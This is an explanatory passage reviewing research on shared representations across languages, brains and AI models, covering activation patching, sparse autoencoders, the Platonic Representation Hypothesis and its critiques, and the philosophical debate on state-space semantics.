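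They began with three language models of the same design, BERT, each trained on text in only one of the languages. For every sentence, they averaged a model's activation patterns across the words. They used Procrustes alignment to fit a rotation from one model's patterns to another's on half of the sentences, then tested it on the other half. The correlation between the rotated patterns and the other model's actual patterns was 0.115 on average, after subtracting the value for untrained models. It rose from 0.054 in the first layer to 0.154 in the later middle layers, then fell to 0.116 in the last.

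These correlations are weak but higher than those untrained networks produce from features such as word order and word frequency. They may also understate the similarity, because each pattern has 768 values, so a rotation has almost 300,000 adjustable numbers to fit from only about 825 sentences. English and French matched each other better than either matched Chinese.

For the brain comparison, Zada and colleagues fitted a linear map from a model's patterns to one listener's responses, voxel by voxel. They fitted the map on eight of the story's nine parts and tested it on the ninth. An English speaker's map, given the English text, predicted that speaker's brain responses. They then compared these predictions with the average responses of the French or Chinese listeners to the same sentences.

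The predictions succeeded across much of the brain's language network and in other regions that help people follow a story. They were slightly less accurate across languages than within one, most clearly in areas that process sound. The voxels that were easiest to predict within a language were also the easiest across languages, with a correlation of 0.974 between the two maps. This correlation compares where prediction worked, so it doesn't mean the responses themselves were 97% alike.

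This test gives more evidence about the listeners than about the language models. The prediction used only the English model and an English speaker's responses, so its success means that Chinese listeners responded similarly to the same sentences in the same parts of the brain. It could have succeeded even if the English and Chinese models had different codes. *Multilingual Computational Models Reveal Shared Brain* (2025) tests the models' part more directly. It trained brain-prediction models on some languages, and they also worked for languages they had not been trained on, even ones from different families.

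Listeners might also respond alike because the versions sound alike in some respects, such as where the narrator pauses. In an earlier experiment by Honey and others, which Zada and colleagues describe, English speakers who knew no Russian listened to a story in Russian. Their brain activity matched that of Russian speakers only in the auditory cortex. When each group heard the story in its own language, the match extended to temporal, frontal and parietal regions. Both groups heard the same sounds in the Russian version, so sound alone can't explain the wider match.

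Zada and colleagues still found that some features of speech carry over between languages. They used Whisper, a network that transcribes speech in many languages, and trained simple classifiers to detect the 19 speech sounds that English, French and Chinese share. A classifier trained on one language recognised these sounds in the others, and it did better with features from the last layer of Whisper's sound-processing half than with features from the first. Features from the last layer also predicted listeners' brain activity across languages, especially in the early auditory cortex, so successful prediction across languages does not always indicate shared meaning.

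In another test, Zada and colleagues had the story translated into 55 more languages and passed all the versions through a single multilingual model. They fitted maps from the model's patterns to brain activity using the text in each listener's own language, then replaced that text with one of the translations. Predictions were more accurate when the translation was in a language closer to the listener's own. The correlation between closeness and accuracy was 0.87 for English listeners and 0.79 for French listeners. I think this is mostly evidence about the multilingual model, because the English listeners' maps were fitted to the model's patterns for English text. Translations with similar patterns would therefore give better predictions whether or not a listener's brain keeps some trace of the language family.

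The choice of story also makes agreement more likely. *The Little Prince* is a children's book, and professional translators tried to preserve its meaning. Differences between the languages might be clearer in a text that depends on puns, local law or forms of address.

### Moving a concept between prompts

In a language model, researchers can not only compare patterns across languages but also copy a pattern from one language into the model's processing of another. A transformer, the usual design for language models, keeps a list of numbers for each word or piece of a word, and each layer adds its result to those numbers. In activation patching, researchers copy the numbers from one run of the model into another, then let the later layers continue as normal. The change in the output is evidence of what the copied numbers contained.

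*Separating Tongue from Thought* (2024) applies this to translation. Each prompt shows the model a few translated words and then a new word to translate. Suppose one prompt leads the model to translate the German word for "book" into Italian, and another leads it to translate the French word for "lemon" into Chinese. The researcher copies the activation pattern at some layer from the first run into the second. The model might then produce any of these answers:

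| Answer after patching | What the copied pattern carried |
|---|---|
| "Lemon" in Chinese | Nothing that changed the answer |
| "Book" in Chinese | The concept, but not the output language |
| "Lemon" in Italian | The output language, but not the concept |
| "Book" in Italian | Both |

To score an answer, the researchers added up the probabilities of all the tokens that could begin a word for that concept in that language. They found that the output language appears in the patterns at an earlier layer than the concept does. By choosing the layer, they could change the language without changing the concept, or the reverse.

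They also averaged the patterns for one concept across prompts in several languages and inserted the average, and the model translated better. If each language had an unrelated code for "book", averaging would dilute all of them, and one would expect the model to translate worse. A natural explanation is that the patterns have a common part, which averaging preserves while it cancels some of what is specific to each prompt.

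This is stronger evidence than a successful stitch between two networks, because the later layers used the foreign pattern unchanged, without a trained connector that could have created the match. But the test concerns single words with straightforward translations, and the task requires the model to connect the two languages. A model could use a common code when translating and rely more on separate ones when answering questions.

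Zada and colleagues cite work by Lindsey and others, who found that multilingual models share features for concepts mainly in the middle layers, while features specific to one language are mainly in the early and late layers. This makes sense for a system that has to take in words in one language and produce words in another. In other models, researchers have found neurons specific to a language and used them to change the output language.

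Languages mark the same grammatical distinctions in different ways. English usually adds an "s" for the plural, while Chinese usually leaves the noun unchanged. To look for representations of grammar that languages share, researchers use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rebuilds the model's activation patterns from a small number of active features. If one feature is active for plural nouns in several languages, it may stand for "plural" in general. A researcher can test this by suppressing the feature and seeing whether the model handles plurals worse in all of those languages. *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* (Bogdanov and Huang, 2026) reports that Brinkmann and colleagues found features for grammatical concepts that several languages share, and confirmed their role through interventions. Smithsonian magazine's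 *How Does a Bilingual Speaker's Brain Process Two Languages?* describes how research on bilingual people is moving towards a similar view, that one flexible mechanism supports grammar in all of a person's languages.

### Reasoning features that don't always swap

Bogdanov and Huang's own experiments give less support to the idea of one shared code. They gave five small language models 250 school mathematics problems in English, German, French, Spanish, Russian and Chinese, and kept only the problems that a model solved correctly in all six, so the models' answers were the same across languages. They then trained sparse autoencoders on the activity in the layers where the geometry of the different languages matched best, as measured by CKA. Each autoencoder described a pattern of activity using at most 128 active features.

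The number of these features that two languages shared for the same problem varied greatly between models. A second type of autoencoder also had to give similar features to all the patterns from the same problem, whatever the language. This requirement raised the CKA between languages at nearly every layer in every model.

To test whether the shared features do the same job, Bogdanov and Huang replaced the values of features active in both languages in one run with their values from the other. They measured how much this changed the model's probabilities for the next token at the point where the reasoning ends and the answer begins. They then subtracted the change caused by swaps within one language and divided by the number of shared features. A smaller result means the features are more interchangeable.

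| Model | Features shared, ordinary autoencoder | Where the second autoencoder's features were more interchangeable |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B | From 11–15% in the earlier layers tested to 50–62% in the later ones | All 25 layers |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4–6% | 7 of 17 layers |
| Phi-3-mini | 1–17% | Mainly the first 6 of 20 layers |
| Gemma-3-4B | 87–96% | None of 16 layers |

In Llama, the new training raised CKA by up to 0.67, more than in any other model, but it made the features more interchangeable in fewer than half of the layers. In Gemma, it raised CKA but made the features less interchangeable in every layer. So greater geometric similarity between two languages' features did not reliably mean that values from one language would work in the other.

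Only the autoencoders changed, not the language models. The rise in CKA shows that one can train a description of a network to look more alike across languages. It doesn't show that the network's own code became more alike, so perhaps it's unsurprising that the features didn't always become easier to swap.

The score is the disruption per shared feature, so it can also make the new features look better than they are. Suppose swapping 20 shared features causes a disruption of 0.2, or 0.01 per feature. If a second autoencoder finds 80 shared features and swapping them causes a disruption of 0.4, the score improves to 0.005, even though the total disruption has doubled. The actual second autoencoder found more shared features in the Qwen models, where it did best.

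The low percentages for Llama and Phi don't rule out a shared geometry either. Each feature is tied to a direction in the space of activity, so a model that stored two languages in the same arrangement but along rotated axes, as the hippocampus seems to, would use different features for each language. The percentages may also be low because these two models' autoencoders had the least data to learn from, since Llama and Phi solved only 60 and 63 of the problems in all six languages, against 137 to 202 for the other models. Bogdanov and Huang attribute the differences mainly to the models' design, but the amount of data varied as well.

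In their controls, swapping in values from the same problem in another language usually disturbed the model less than swapping in values from a different problem (86% of comparisons) or random values (93%). This is good evidence that the languages share some features, but much weaker evidence of a common reasoning process that doesn't depend on the language.

### Facts that stay in one language

Some language models give a different founding date for Timbuktu depending on the language of the question. This can happen even if the model has a common code for every concept involved. It may represent the city and the idea of founding in the same way in both languages, but have learned the city's founding date from texts in only one of them. Or it may have learned different dates from different texts, since historians can date the city's origin only approximately.

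A single pair of conflicting answers is not enough to show that a model's knowledge is tied to a language. Models often generate words partly at random, so a researcher should first check how much the answer varies when the question is repeated in the same language. It also helps to use facts that all reliable sources agree on.

Bogdanov and Huang cite a finding by Ifergan and colleagues that a model can answer very consistently across languages without having shared internal representations. It might have learned the same fact separately in each language. One way to check is to alter the fact inside the model using one language, then ask about it in the other. If the answer changes only in the first language, the model probably stores the fact separately for each.

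In *Beyond the Rosetta Stone*, Blum, Filippova and colleagues (2025) studied how such separation arises by training small transformers from scratch on artificial data, controlling which facts appeared in which language. During one phase of learning, the models formed either a unified representation of the same fact across languages or separate ones. The models needed unified representations to answer a question in one language about a fact that had appeared only in another.

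The outcome depended on how much the language of a text revealed about the facts in it, and on how easily the model could detect the language. If the English texts are all about one group of people and the French texts about another, the language helps predict the answer, so training rewards the model for treating the languages differently. If both languages cover the same people, the language doesn't help. Blum and colleagues could make knowledge transfer more or less well by changing the mix of data and the way the text was divided into tokens.

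A commercial model trained on a large part of the internet is much more complex than a small model trained on artificial facts, and it could unify some facts across languages while keeping others separate. But the condition that favours separation is common in real text. A local politician or a minor battle may appear almost entirely in one language, while cats, dogs and plural nouns appear in every language. That would explain why experiments on everyday concepts and grammar find so much sharing between languages, while factual answers still depend on the language of the question.

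The brain studies don't settle whether people's factual knowledge is any less tied to a language. Yan's patients heard matching material in English and Spanish, and Zada and colleagues' listeners all heard the same story. These experiments are good evidence that different codes can preserve the relations between common words, and that translated sentences evoke similar responses in speakers of different languages. But neither tested a fact that someone had learned in only one language. Such a test could have a mechanic read a correction in the English manual and then repair the pump using the uncorrected Chinese one.

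## Whether AI models converge on one representation

Languages can share features inside a single model because one set of weights handles all of them. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed something much broader, that separately trained AI models become more alike inside as they improve and are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even if one learns only from pictures and another only from text. The name refers to Plato's prisoners in a cave, who see only the shadows of real things. In this analogy, pictures and sentences are the shadows, and models trained on enough of either would come to represent the world that casts them.

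According to Quanta Magazine, the idea dates from early 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT. It was becoming clear that training larger networks on more data made them better at many tasks, but it was unclear why. Phillip Isola and Minyoung Huh, then a graduate student in Isola's laboratory, began meeting regularly.

### Reasons to expect convergence

Huh and colleagues expect convergence partly because every additional task rules out some representations. A network can tell cats from dogs in many ways, but fewer of those ways also let it judge distances and name breeds. A larger network is also more likely to be able to express the best representation, if there is one, whereas two small networks may learn different approximations of it. Finally, networks tend to find simple solutions, and Huh and colleagues suspect this tendency is stronger in larger networks.

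The tasks a network must solve constrain what it computes more than how it arranges its activity patterns. Braun and colleagues proved that linear networks can perform well on new data with different hidden geometries, but that requiring small weights can determine the geometry. Whether networks converge on one representation therefore depends heavily on training that favors simple solutions, such as those with small weights.

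Huh and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for an idealised world, in which every event produces exactly one picture and exactly one sentence. A contrastive model learns to tell observations that occur close together in time from randomly paired ones. With enough data and a large enough model, the dot product of its patterns for observations a and b becomes

f(a)·f(b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a)·P(b))] + c,

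where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur near each other and c is a constant. If dogs and leashes each turn up in 1% of moments and turn up together in 0.5%, they coincide 50 times as often as they would by chance, and the logarithm is about 3.9. This number depends only on how often the events occur. A model of the pictures and a model of the sentences would therefore have the same table of dot products apart from the constant, and CKA between them would be 1.

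Real pictures and sentences don't correspond one to one. Huh and colleagues ask how a picture could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech", or how a sentence could convey the experience of a total eclipse. They expect two models to converge only as far as their inputs carry the same information. As a check on real data, they built one layout of colours based on which colours occur together in photographs, and another based on language models. Both roughly resembled the layout of colours in human perception.

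### Neighbours among pictures and captions

The researchers' main test used 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. A vision model processed the pictures and a language model processed the captions. The researchers then measured nearest-neighbour agreement between the two models, using ten neighbours for each item.

A smaller version uses five items, with two neighbours for each. Suppose the vision model places its pictures along a line, with the cat at 0, the dog at 2, the wolf at 3, the bus at 10 and the car at 12. The language model places the captions with the wolf at 0, the dog at 4, the cat at 5, the car at 9 and the bus at 11. Dogs look like wolves, but people write about dogs together with cats.

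| Item | Nearest pictures | Nearest captions | Share in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | Dog, wolf | Dog, car | 0.5 |
| Dog | Wolf, cat | Cat, wolf | 1 |
| Wolf | Dog, cat | Dog, cat | 1 |
| Bus | Car, wolf | Car, cat | 0.5 |
| Car | Bus, wolf | Bus, cat | 0.5 |

The average is 0.7, but a random pairing of captions with pictures scores 0.5 on average, because each item has only four possible neighbours. Of the 120 possible pairings, 24 (one in five) score 0.7 or more.

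With 1,024 items and ten neighbours, a random pairing scores only about 0.01. Huh and colleagues found scores of up to 0.16, and these were steadily higher for language models that predicted text better. CLIP vision models, which were trained on pictures with captions, matched language models better than other vision models did, but this advantage shrank after further training to classify pictures. In a separate comparison of 78 vision models, those that did well on many tasks were more similar to one another.

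A score of 0.16 means a picture and its caption share, on average, fewer than two of their ten neighbours. Huh and colleagues leave open whether this score reflects strong agreement obscured by noise or poor agreement with major differences left to explain.

### Why larger models score higher by chance

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) asked in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* whether larger models would score as more similar even if they had nothing in common. With CKA, they would, because the score expected by chance rises with the number of units per stimulus, as Murphy and colleagues showed with their formula. The models in this test had between about 0.2 and 8 units for each of the 1,024 pictures.

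Larger models also have more layers. Huh and colleagues compared every layer of one model with every layer of the other and reported the highest score. Two models with 12 layers each allow 144 comparisons, and two with 48 layers each allow 2,304. The highest of 2,304 chance scores will usually exceed the highest of 144.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by measuring how high the score goes when there is nothing to find. They shuffle the captions so that each picture gets a random one, then repeat the whole procedure, including the search for the best pair of layers. Each shuffle applies to all of a model's layers at once. Hundreds of shuffles give a null distribution, which is the range of scores that chance produces for these particular models. If s is the real score and t is the score that only 5% of the shuffles exceed, the calibrated score is

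(s − t) / (1 − t),

or zero if s is below t. Suppose that two small models score 0.30 with a threshold of 0.10, and two large ones score 0.44 with a threshold of 0.28. Both pairs have a calibrated score of 0.22, so the larger models' apparent advantage was an effect of size. In the five-item example the threshold is 0.9, which reduces the score of 0.7 to zero.

They applied this calibration to 204 pairs, each with one vision model and one language model, and calculated how strongly each measure's score correlated with the language model's ability.

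| Measure | Correlation with ability, before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes (48 pairs only) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour agreement, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbour agreement, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Every pair still matched better than chance, even on the global measures, but the increase with ability, which suggests convergence, mostly disappeared. The correlation of 0.45 for linear CKA is still moderate, so the result for debiased CKA is more convincing.

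The trend in neighbour agreement remains after calibration because its chance level is k/(n − 1) for k neighbours and n items, regardless of how many units the models have. This chance level is about 0.01, so calibration removes little.

Agreeing on distances is a stricter requirement than agreeing on neighbours. In the five-item example, both models list the dog and the cat as the wolf's neighbours, but their distances from the wolf are 1 and 3 among the pictures and 4 and 5 among the captions. Gröger and colleagues tested for agreement on distances using a form of CKA that responds mainly to distances between nearby items, and found none after calibration. They therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, in which models converge on which items are near which. The Platonic hypothesis implies this one, since identical geometries have identical neighbours, but the Aristotelian hypothesis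 could be true even if the Platonic one is false. They don't know why models would converge on neighbours but not on distances.

### Searching millions of pictures

An item's ten nearest neighbours out of 1,024 may not be close enough to count as "local". In such a small collection, a photograph of a particular car may have no close match, so its nearest neighbours in both models are simply other vehicles. Among millions of items, the vision model can find a car in the same pose and the language model can find a caption about the same make of car, but these are usually different items.

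Koepke, Zverev and colleagues tested this in *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) by enlarging the collection of items. For one vision model and one language model, agreement on the ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 among 1,024 items to 0.008 among 15 million, and agreement on the single nearest neighbour fell from 0.058 to 0.001. Chance agreement also falls as the collection grows, and these scores are still far above it. But pairs of vision models and pairs of language models kept much more of their agreement in the same large collections, so the number of items can't explain the whole drop.

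Agreement remained stable when the number of neighbours was kept at 1% of the collection as it grew, about the same share as ten out of 1,024. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the agreement that survived Gröger and colleagues' calibration is mostly about broad categories. Among a million items, the link between agreement and the language model's ability likewise disappeared for ten neighbours and returned when the number of neighbours was 1% of the collection.

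They also repeated the original test with 55 language models. When they measured the models' ability with benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge, the newer and stronger models matched the vision model less well than the earlier trend predicted, and agreement seemed to level off. The trend partly continued when they used benchmarks closer to plain text prediction. The vision model itself could be limiting agreement, though the levelling off appeared with all four sizes they used.

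Captions leave out much of what a picture shows, so Koepke and colleagues generated captions of up to 500 words for ImageNet photographs. Longer captions improved the match between vision and language models only up to about 100 to 250 words. At that length, the RSA score between a vision model and a language model was still only 51–58% of the score between two vision models. The researchers conclude that the two kinds of model share a coarse layout but organise the details differently.

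Some of their figures fit this conclusion less well. For pictures within a single class, such as one breed of dog, the match between vision and language models was 77–85% of the match between vision models. For the layout of whole classes, the match between vision and language models was 0.79, about 84% of the 0.94 for the least similar pair of vision models. By this comparison, the models match no worse on fine detail than on coarse layout, so the drop in larger collections is better evidence for their view.

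Part of any low score also comes from the data. Giving each picture several captions, or each caption several pictures, lowered neighbour agreement although the models were unchanged. A picture's nearest neighbour may then be another picture with the same caption, which leaves no separate caption to match that neighbour.

### Shared attributes, different weights

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, 2026) offers an explanation for why models might agree on neighbours but not on distances. It starts from the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a model's pattern for a thing is roughly a weighted sum of directions, one for each of the thing's attributes. The thing's attributes are the same for every model, but the directions, the weights and the errors in this approximation differ between models.

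Suppose a dog shares the attributes "animal", "furry" and "pet" with a cat, but only "animal" and "furry" with a wolf. If the attributes' directions are nearly perpendicular, the dot product of two patterns is close to what you get by multiplying their weights for each shared attribute and adding the results. A model that gives every attribute a weight of 1 has a dot product of about 3 for the dog and the cat and 2 for the dog and the wolf. A model that gives "animal" a weight of 2 and the others 1 has dot products of about 6 and 5. The cat is more similar to the dog in both models, but in the second the wolf is almost as similar. Bangachev and colleagues prove that if the errors are small and the directions nearly perpendicular, the number of shared attributes largely determines a thing's neighbours, even though the wider geometry can differ between models.

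To test this, they took 30 sets of activation patterns from image models, text models, models trained on both, and language models of up to 4 billion parameters. They trained a sparse autoencoder on each set to extract attribute-like features. Using captioned photographs, they then measured how closely two models agreed on each item's nearest neighbours, both with the original patterns and with the sparse features. Agreement was usually higher with the sparse features, especially when one model worked with images and the other with text.

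The explanation predicts this, but a sparse autoencoder also discards whatever it can't rebuild from a few features, including some noise. A method that removed noise without finding any attributes might also improve agreement. Subtracting each model's average pattern was enough to improve agreement for every pair of models.

They also found that language models and text-embedding models agree more about common words than about rare ones. The drop in agreement was roughly proportional to 1/√f, where f is the word's frequency, which is also how the error of an average grows as the sample shrinks. The pattern held for nouns, verbs and adjectives separately, and for words that every model treats as a single token.

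Gröger and colleagues attribute the greater similarity between wider models to a chance effect that shuffling removes. Bangachev and colleagues argue instead that a model with more units can make its attribute directions more nearly perpendicular, so that attributes interfere less and the similarities between patterns come closer to the true overlap in attributes. They found that the directions learned by the autoencoders did become more nearly perpendicular in wider models, but the original patterns did not.

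Both effects could exist. But if width made models' overall geometry more similar, some of the increase in CKA should remain after the shuffling correction. For debiased CKA, the trend with ability disappeared. The benefit that Bangachev and colleagues describe may therefore be limited to neighbours.

They also doubt the mathematical argument by Huh and colleagues. How often things occur together may differ between training sets, and a table of these frequencies for billions of items may not fit into patterns of about 4,000 numbers. It is unclear why the result for contrastive models should apply to language models trained in other ways.

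### Links without distances

In Gröger and colleagues' comparison, the local measure depended only on which items are neighbours, while the global measures depended on numerical distances or similarities. The difference in results could therefore come from the numerical values rather than from the local or global scale. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) separates these explanations by adding a global measure that does not depend on numerical distances.

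Their measure uses the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the items with the smallest total length. The score is the share of links that the two models' trees have in common. In the five-item example, the tree for the pictures links cat to dog, dog to wolf, wolf to bus and bus to car. The tree for the captions links wolf to dog, dog to cat, cat to car and car to bus. Three of the four links match, so the score is 0.75.

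On the same 204 pairs of models, with the same calibration, the tree score also rose with model size. All pairs scored above chance, and their order by tree score was nearly the same as their order by neighbour agreement (rank correlation 0.968). You et al. conclude that models converge on global as well as local relations.

However, the tree may capture less of the global layout than it seems to, because a minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. At most two items can share such a link, when each is the other's nearest neighbour, so at least half of the links in any tree join nearest neighbours. In the five-item example, all three matching links are of this kind, while the only link between the animals and the vehicles, which describes the global layout, differs. The very high correlation with neighbour agreement could have the same cause. Scoring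 only the links that don't join nearest neighbours would better test the disagreement with Gröger and colleagues. The existing test also used the same 1,024 items, so Koepke and colleagues' objection applies to it.

You and colleagues then required the lengths of the shared links to agree. After putting the two models' distances on a common scale, they multiplied each shared link by a weight,

w = exp(−|log(d/d′)| / τ),

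where d and d′ are the link's lengths in the two models and a smaller τ is stricter. If one length is twice the other, the link counts for a half when τ is 1 and for about a thousandth when τ is 0.1.

| Strictness | Neighbour score that remains | Tree score that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Links only | 100% | 100% |
| τ = 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| τ = 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| τ = 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

The increase with model size also flattened, which is more informative than the lower scores because stricter weights necessarily lower scores, as You and colleagues acknowledge. This flattening supports Gröger and colleagues' finding that models don't converge on distances, and it holds at both scales. The models may still disagree only modestly about distances. With τ at 1, a link whose lengths differ by 15–20% would keep about 85% of its weight, so the typical difference may be around that size.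 Whether this is a lot depends on how much the distances vary within each model, since they often vary little in high-dimensional spaces.

### Predictions about the brain

Huh and colleagues mention similarities between networks and brains only briefly. López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, derive predictions from the hypothesis. If brains represent the same underlying reality, then larger models should match brain activity better than smaller ones, models trained on more tasks better than specialised ones, and models trained on several kinds of input better than those trained on one. Bangachev and colleagues cite this work among the evidence that convergence extends to the human brain.

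These predictions are useful tests because any of them could fail, but they could also succeed for other reasons. If researchers measure the match by linear predictivity, a larger model gives the fit more units to choose from and more layers to search. Researchers could adapt the calibration for pairs of models by shuffling the brain responses and repeating the entire fit for each model. A larger model's advantage would then have to exceed what its size produces by chance.

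### Neurons and features that recur

Two models can place the same inputs near each other, and even share a full geometry, without having any matching units, as codes A and B showed. Whether a unit would also appear in another model matters to anyone trying to work out what that unit does.

In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li, Yosinski and colleagues trained copies of an image classifier from different random starting weights and paired units whose activity correlated. Some units had a close counterpart in the other networks, while others had none. Some groups of units covered the same small subspace as a group in another network but divided it along different axes. In 2023, Dravid and colleagues found "Rosetta neurons", units that respond to the same visual patterns in a range of vision models.

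In language models such units seem to be rare. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2024) used 100 million tokens of text to compare five models that had the same design but different random starting weights. Only 1–5% of the neurons had counterparts that consistently activated on the same inputs, though many of those had a clear interpretation. The share is probably lower for models that also differ in design.

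Sparse autoencoder features might recur more often, because they don't have to line up with single neurons. Bangachev and colleagues paired each feature in one model with a feature in another to maximize the total match. The match exceeded the average for shuffled data by thousands of standard deviations. With so much data, even a weak match would be this far from chance. The result therefore shows that the models' features are related, but not what share of them recurs.

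Some of the mismatch comes from the autoencoders. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained several autoencoders on the same activations from a single model, changing only their random starting weights. Only about 30% of the features recurred when the autoencoders had about 131,000 features and were trained on one part of Llama 3 8B. A comparison between two models therefore needs a baseline from two autoencoders trained on the same model. If 25% of features recur between models and 30% recur within one, most of the difference between the two lists of features is due to the method.

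These results limit how far an interpretation can carry over from one model to another. Suppose a researcher finds a feature in one model that is active when a text describes fraud, and wants to detect the same thing in a second model. The feature's number in the first autoencoder's list won't help, and the second model's autoencoder may have no single matching feature even if the model represents fraud well. That autoencoder might have split the concept into several narrower features or merged it with another. So a feature's absence from an autoencoder's list is only weak evidence that the model lacks the concept.

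A better approach is to run the same texts through both models and fit a linear map between their activation patterns. The researcher can then use the map to carry over the direction for fraud and check it on new texts. Changing the second model's activity along that direction would also test whether the model uses it. This approach may fail even when the neighbour score is high, because two codes can have similar neighbours without being related by a linear map. If Koepke and colleagues are right, broad labels such as "animal" should carry over between image and text models more reliably than labels for fine distinctions.

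### Rival explanations

Huh and colleagues explain convergence by the fact that pictures and text describe the same world. On this view, models represent dogs as more similar to wolves than to buses because dogs are in fact more similar to wolves. The similarity between image and text models' representations is the best evidence for this explanation, because the two kinds of model have no inputs in common. The successful translations by vec2vec are weaker evidence, since most were between text models.

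But pictures and text on the internet have more in common than the world they depict. People choose what to photograph and what to write about, and they sort both by the same human categories. In the main test, people wrote the captions specifically for the pictures. Koepke and colleagues think overlapping internet data is enough to explain agreement on broad categories. Two text models may even have learned from many of the same pages.

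Bangachev and colleagues used ten properties of the models to predict agreement across 435 pairs. Agreement was higher when the less-trained model of a pair had been trained on more text or more images, and when both models were recent. This fits the idea that more data brings models closer to one reality. But larger training sets drawn from the internet are also more likely to overlap, and the analysis can't separate the two explanations. The result for common words is ambiguous in the same way. Two models may agree about "dog" because both have estimated its meaning accurately, or because both were trained on many of the same sentences about dogs.

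Models may also converge because they are trained in similar ways. Bangachev and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Ciernik and others in which models with similar training objectives had more similar representations. In Wu and colleagues' comparison, the training method sometimes seemed to matter more than the architecture. Huh and colleagues accept that researchers' shared preferences may push models towards human-like representations, and that designs often succeed because they suit the available computer chips. If every laboratory uses transformers and trains them in similar ways, their models could become more alike without becoming more accurate.

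Shared methods can't easily explain why a model's neighbours match the right captions, because shuffling the captions removes the match without changing the methods. Something in the data must link each picture to its caption, but it remains unclear whether that link reflects the world itself or how people describe it.

Researchers could separate these explanations by training models on purpose-built data. Training two models in the same way on collections that share no documents or authors would show how much of their agreement depends on overlap. Researchers could also write a large body of text about an invented world in which, for example, wolves live and work with buses. Models trained on that text would presumably agree with one another about wolves and buses, and disagree with any model trained on photographs of real ones. Huh and colleagues' mathematics predicts the same outcome,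 because the formula contains only the frequencies in the data. Models would then be converging on whatever world their data describe, and their agreement would be evidence about the real world only as far as the data are accurate. Some philosophers would still deny that a shared structure settles what the models' representations are about.

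## Whether shared structure settles what is represented

The philosophical argument about shared structure began in the late 1980s, long before anyone compared image models with language models. Paul Churchland started it by proposing that a concept is a position in the space of a network's activation patterns.

One of Churchland's examples was a network that recognised faces from the brightness of 4,096 dots. Townsend (2023), in *Representation in Neural Networks*, explains that the network's patterns of hidden-unit activity for faces lay in one region and those for other scenes in another. The face region had male and female parts, which contained a smaller region for each of the eleven people in the training pictures. Churchland treated the average pattern in a region as the prototype of its category, so a face of ambiguous gender lay about halfway between the male and female prototypes.

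In Churchland's early account, each axis of the neural activity space stood for a property, such as the amount of light in some band of wavelengths, and a pattern's coordinates gave its content. The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore objected in 1992 that this makes it impossible to compare two people. Each person has different neurons, so there is no reason to think the first axis in one brain stands for the same property as the first axis in another. In a passage quoted in *How Can I Know What You Think?* (Laakso and Cottrell, 1998), Fodor and Lepore argue that two such spaces are the same only if their axes have the same meaning. Checking this would require already knowing when states of two brains mean the same thing, which the theory was supposed to explain.

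Another worry was holism, the view that the content of each of a person's thoughts depends on the content of all the others. If a concept is a position among other concepts, any difference between two people's beliefs could make all their concepts differ. Fodor and Lepore believed that people would then never share a thought, which would make communication and language learning impossible.

### Comparing distances instead of axes

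In 1998 Churchland replied that the axes don't matter. One can join a network's prototypes with straight lines to form a solid, and compare its shape with the solid from another network. He suggested scoring the match as

similarity = 1 − average of |AB − A′B′| / (AB + A′B′),

where AB is the length of a line in the first solid and A′B′ is the length of the corresponding line in the second. For the cup, key and shoe, codes A and B score 1, and A and C score 0.66. The formula also penalises a change of scale, since a copy of A with every distance doubled scores only 0.67.

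Churchland's evidence came from a different measure, by Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell. It correlates the distances between patterns in one network with the corresponding distances in another, so it is the same as RSA with Euclidean distances. Laakso and Cottrell trained small networks to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple, using four kinds of input, as if the networks were species with different eyes.

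| Encoding | Input units | What the input describes |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 12 | Light reflected at 12 wavelengths, scaled from 0 to 1 |
| Binary | 96 | The same 12 readings as eight-digit binary numbers |
| Gaussian | 60 | Each reading spread over five units that prefer different values |
| Sequential | 3 | The digits of the sample's number in a list sorted by colour |

In the first experiment, every network had three hidden units, and five networks learned from each encoding. The distances correlated at more than 0.87 between networks with the same encoding. The correlations were above 0.8 across the real, binary and Gaussian encodings, and somewhat lower between these and the sequential encoding.

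The second experiment used only the real and sequential encodings, in networks with one to ten hidden units. Networks with one or two hidden units failed to learn the task. Among the rest, networks of different sizes that used the same encoding correlated at 0.934 on average. The hidden patterns correlated with the inputs at only 0.23 for the real encoding and 0.33 for the sequential one, so the networks had done more than pass on the geometry of their inputs, which is all that randomly wired neurons would do.

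Laakso and Cottrell's work is a good answer to the claim that nobody can compare spaces with different axes. Their evidence that networks trained on different input encodings agree is weaker. The real and Gaussian inputs had almost identical geometries before any learning, and the binary inputs correlated with both at about 0.6. Only the sequential encoding was very different, and in the second experiment its networks correlated with the others at only about 0.3. Laakso and Cottrell attribute this low correlation to shorter training.

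The high correlations may also be weak evidence of which colours the networks treat as alike. Suppose two networks each group every category into a tight cluster, a fifth of all pairs of samples belong to the same category, and the distances between clusters vary by about 20%, independently in each network. The correlation over all pairs would still be about 0.83, because both networks have short distances within categories and long ones between them.

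Townsend found this in networks trained to name the people in photographs. He compared the networks with one another within each of two collections of faces, first using all the pictures and then using the average pattern for each person.

| Compared by | 80 hidden units | 5 to 25 hidden units |
|---|---|---|
| All pictures | 0.94 and 0.88 | 0.83 and 0.74 |
| Average pattern for each person | 0.81 and 0.82 | 0.07 and 0.07 |

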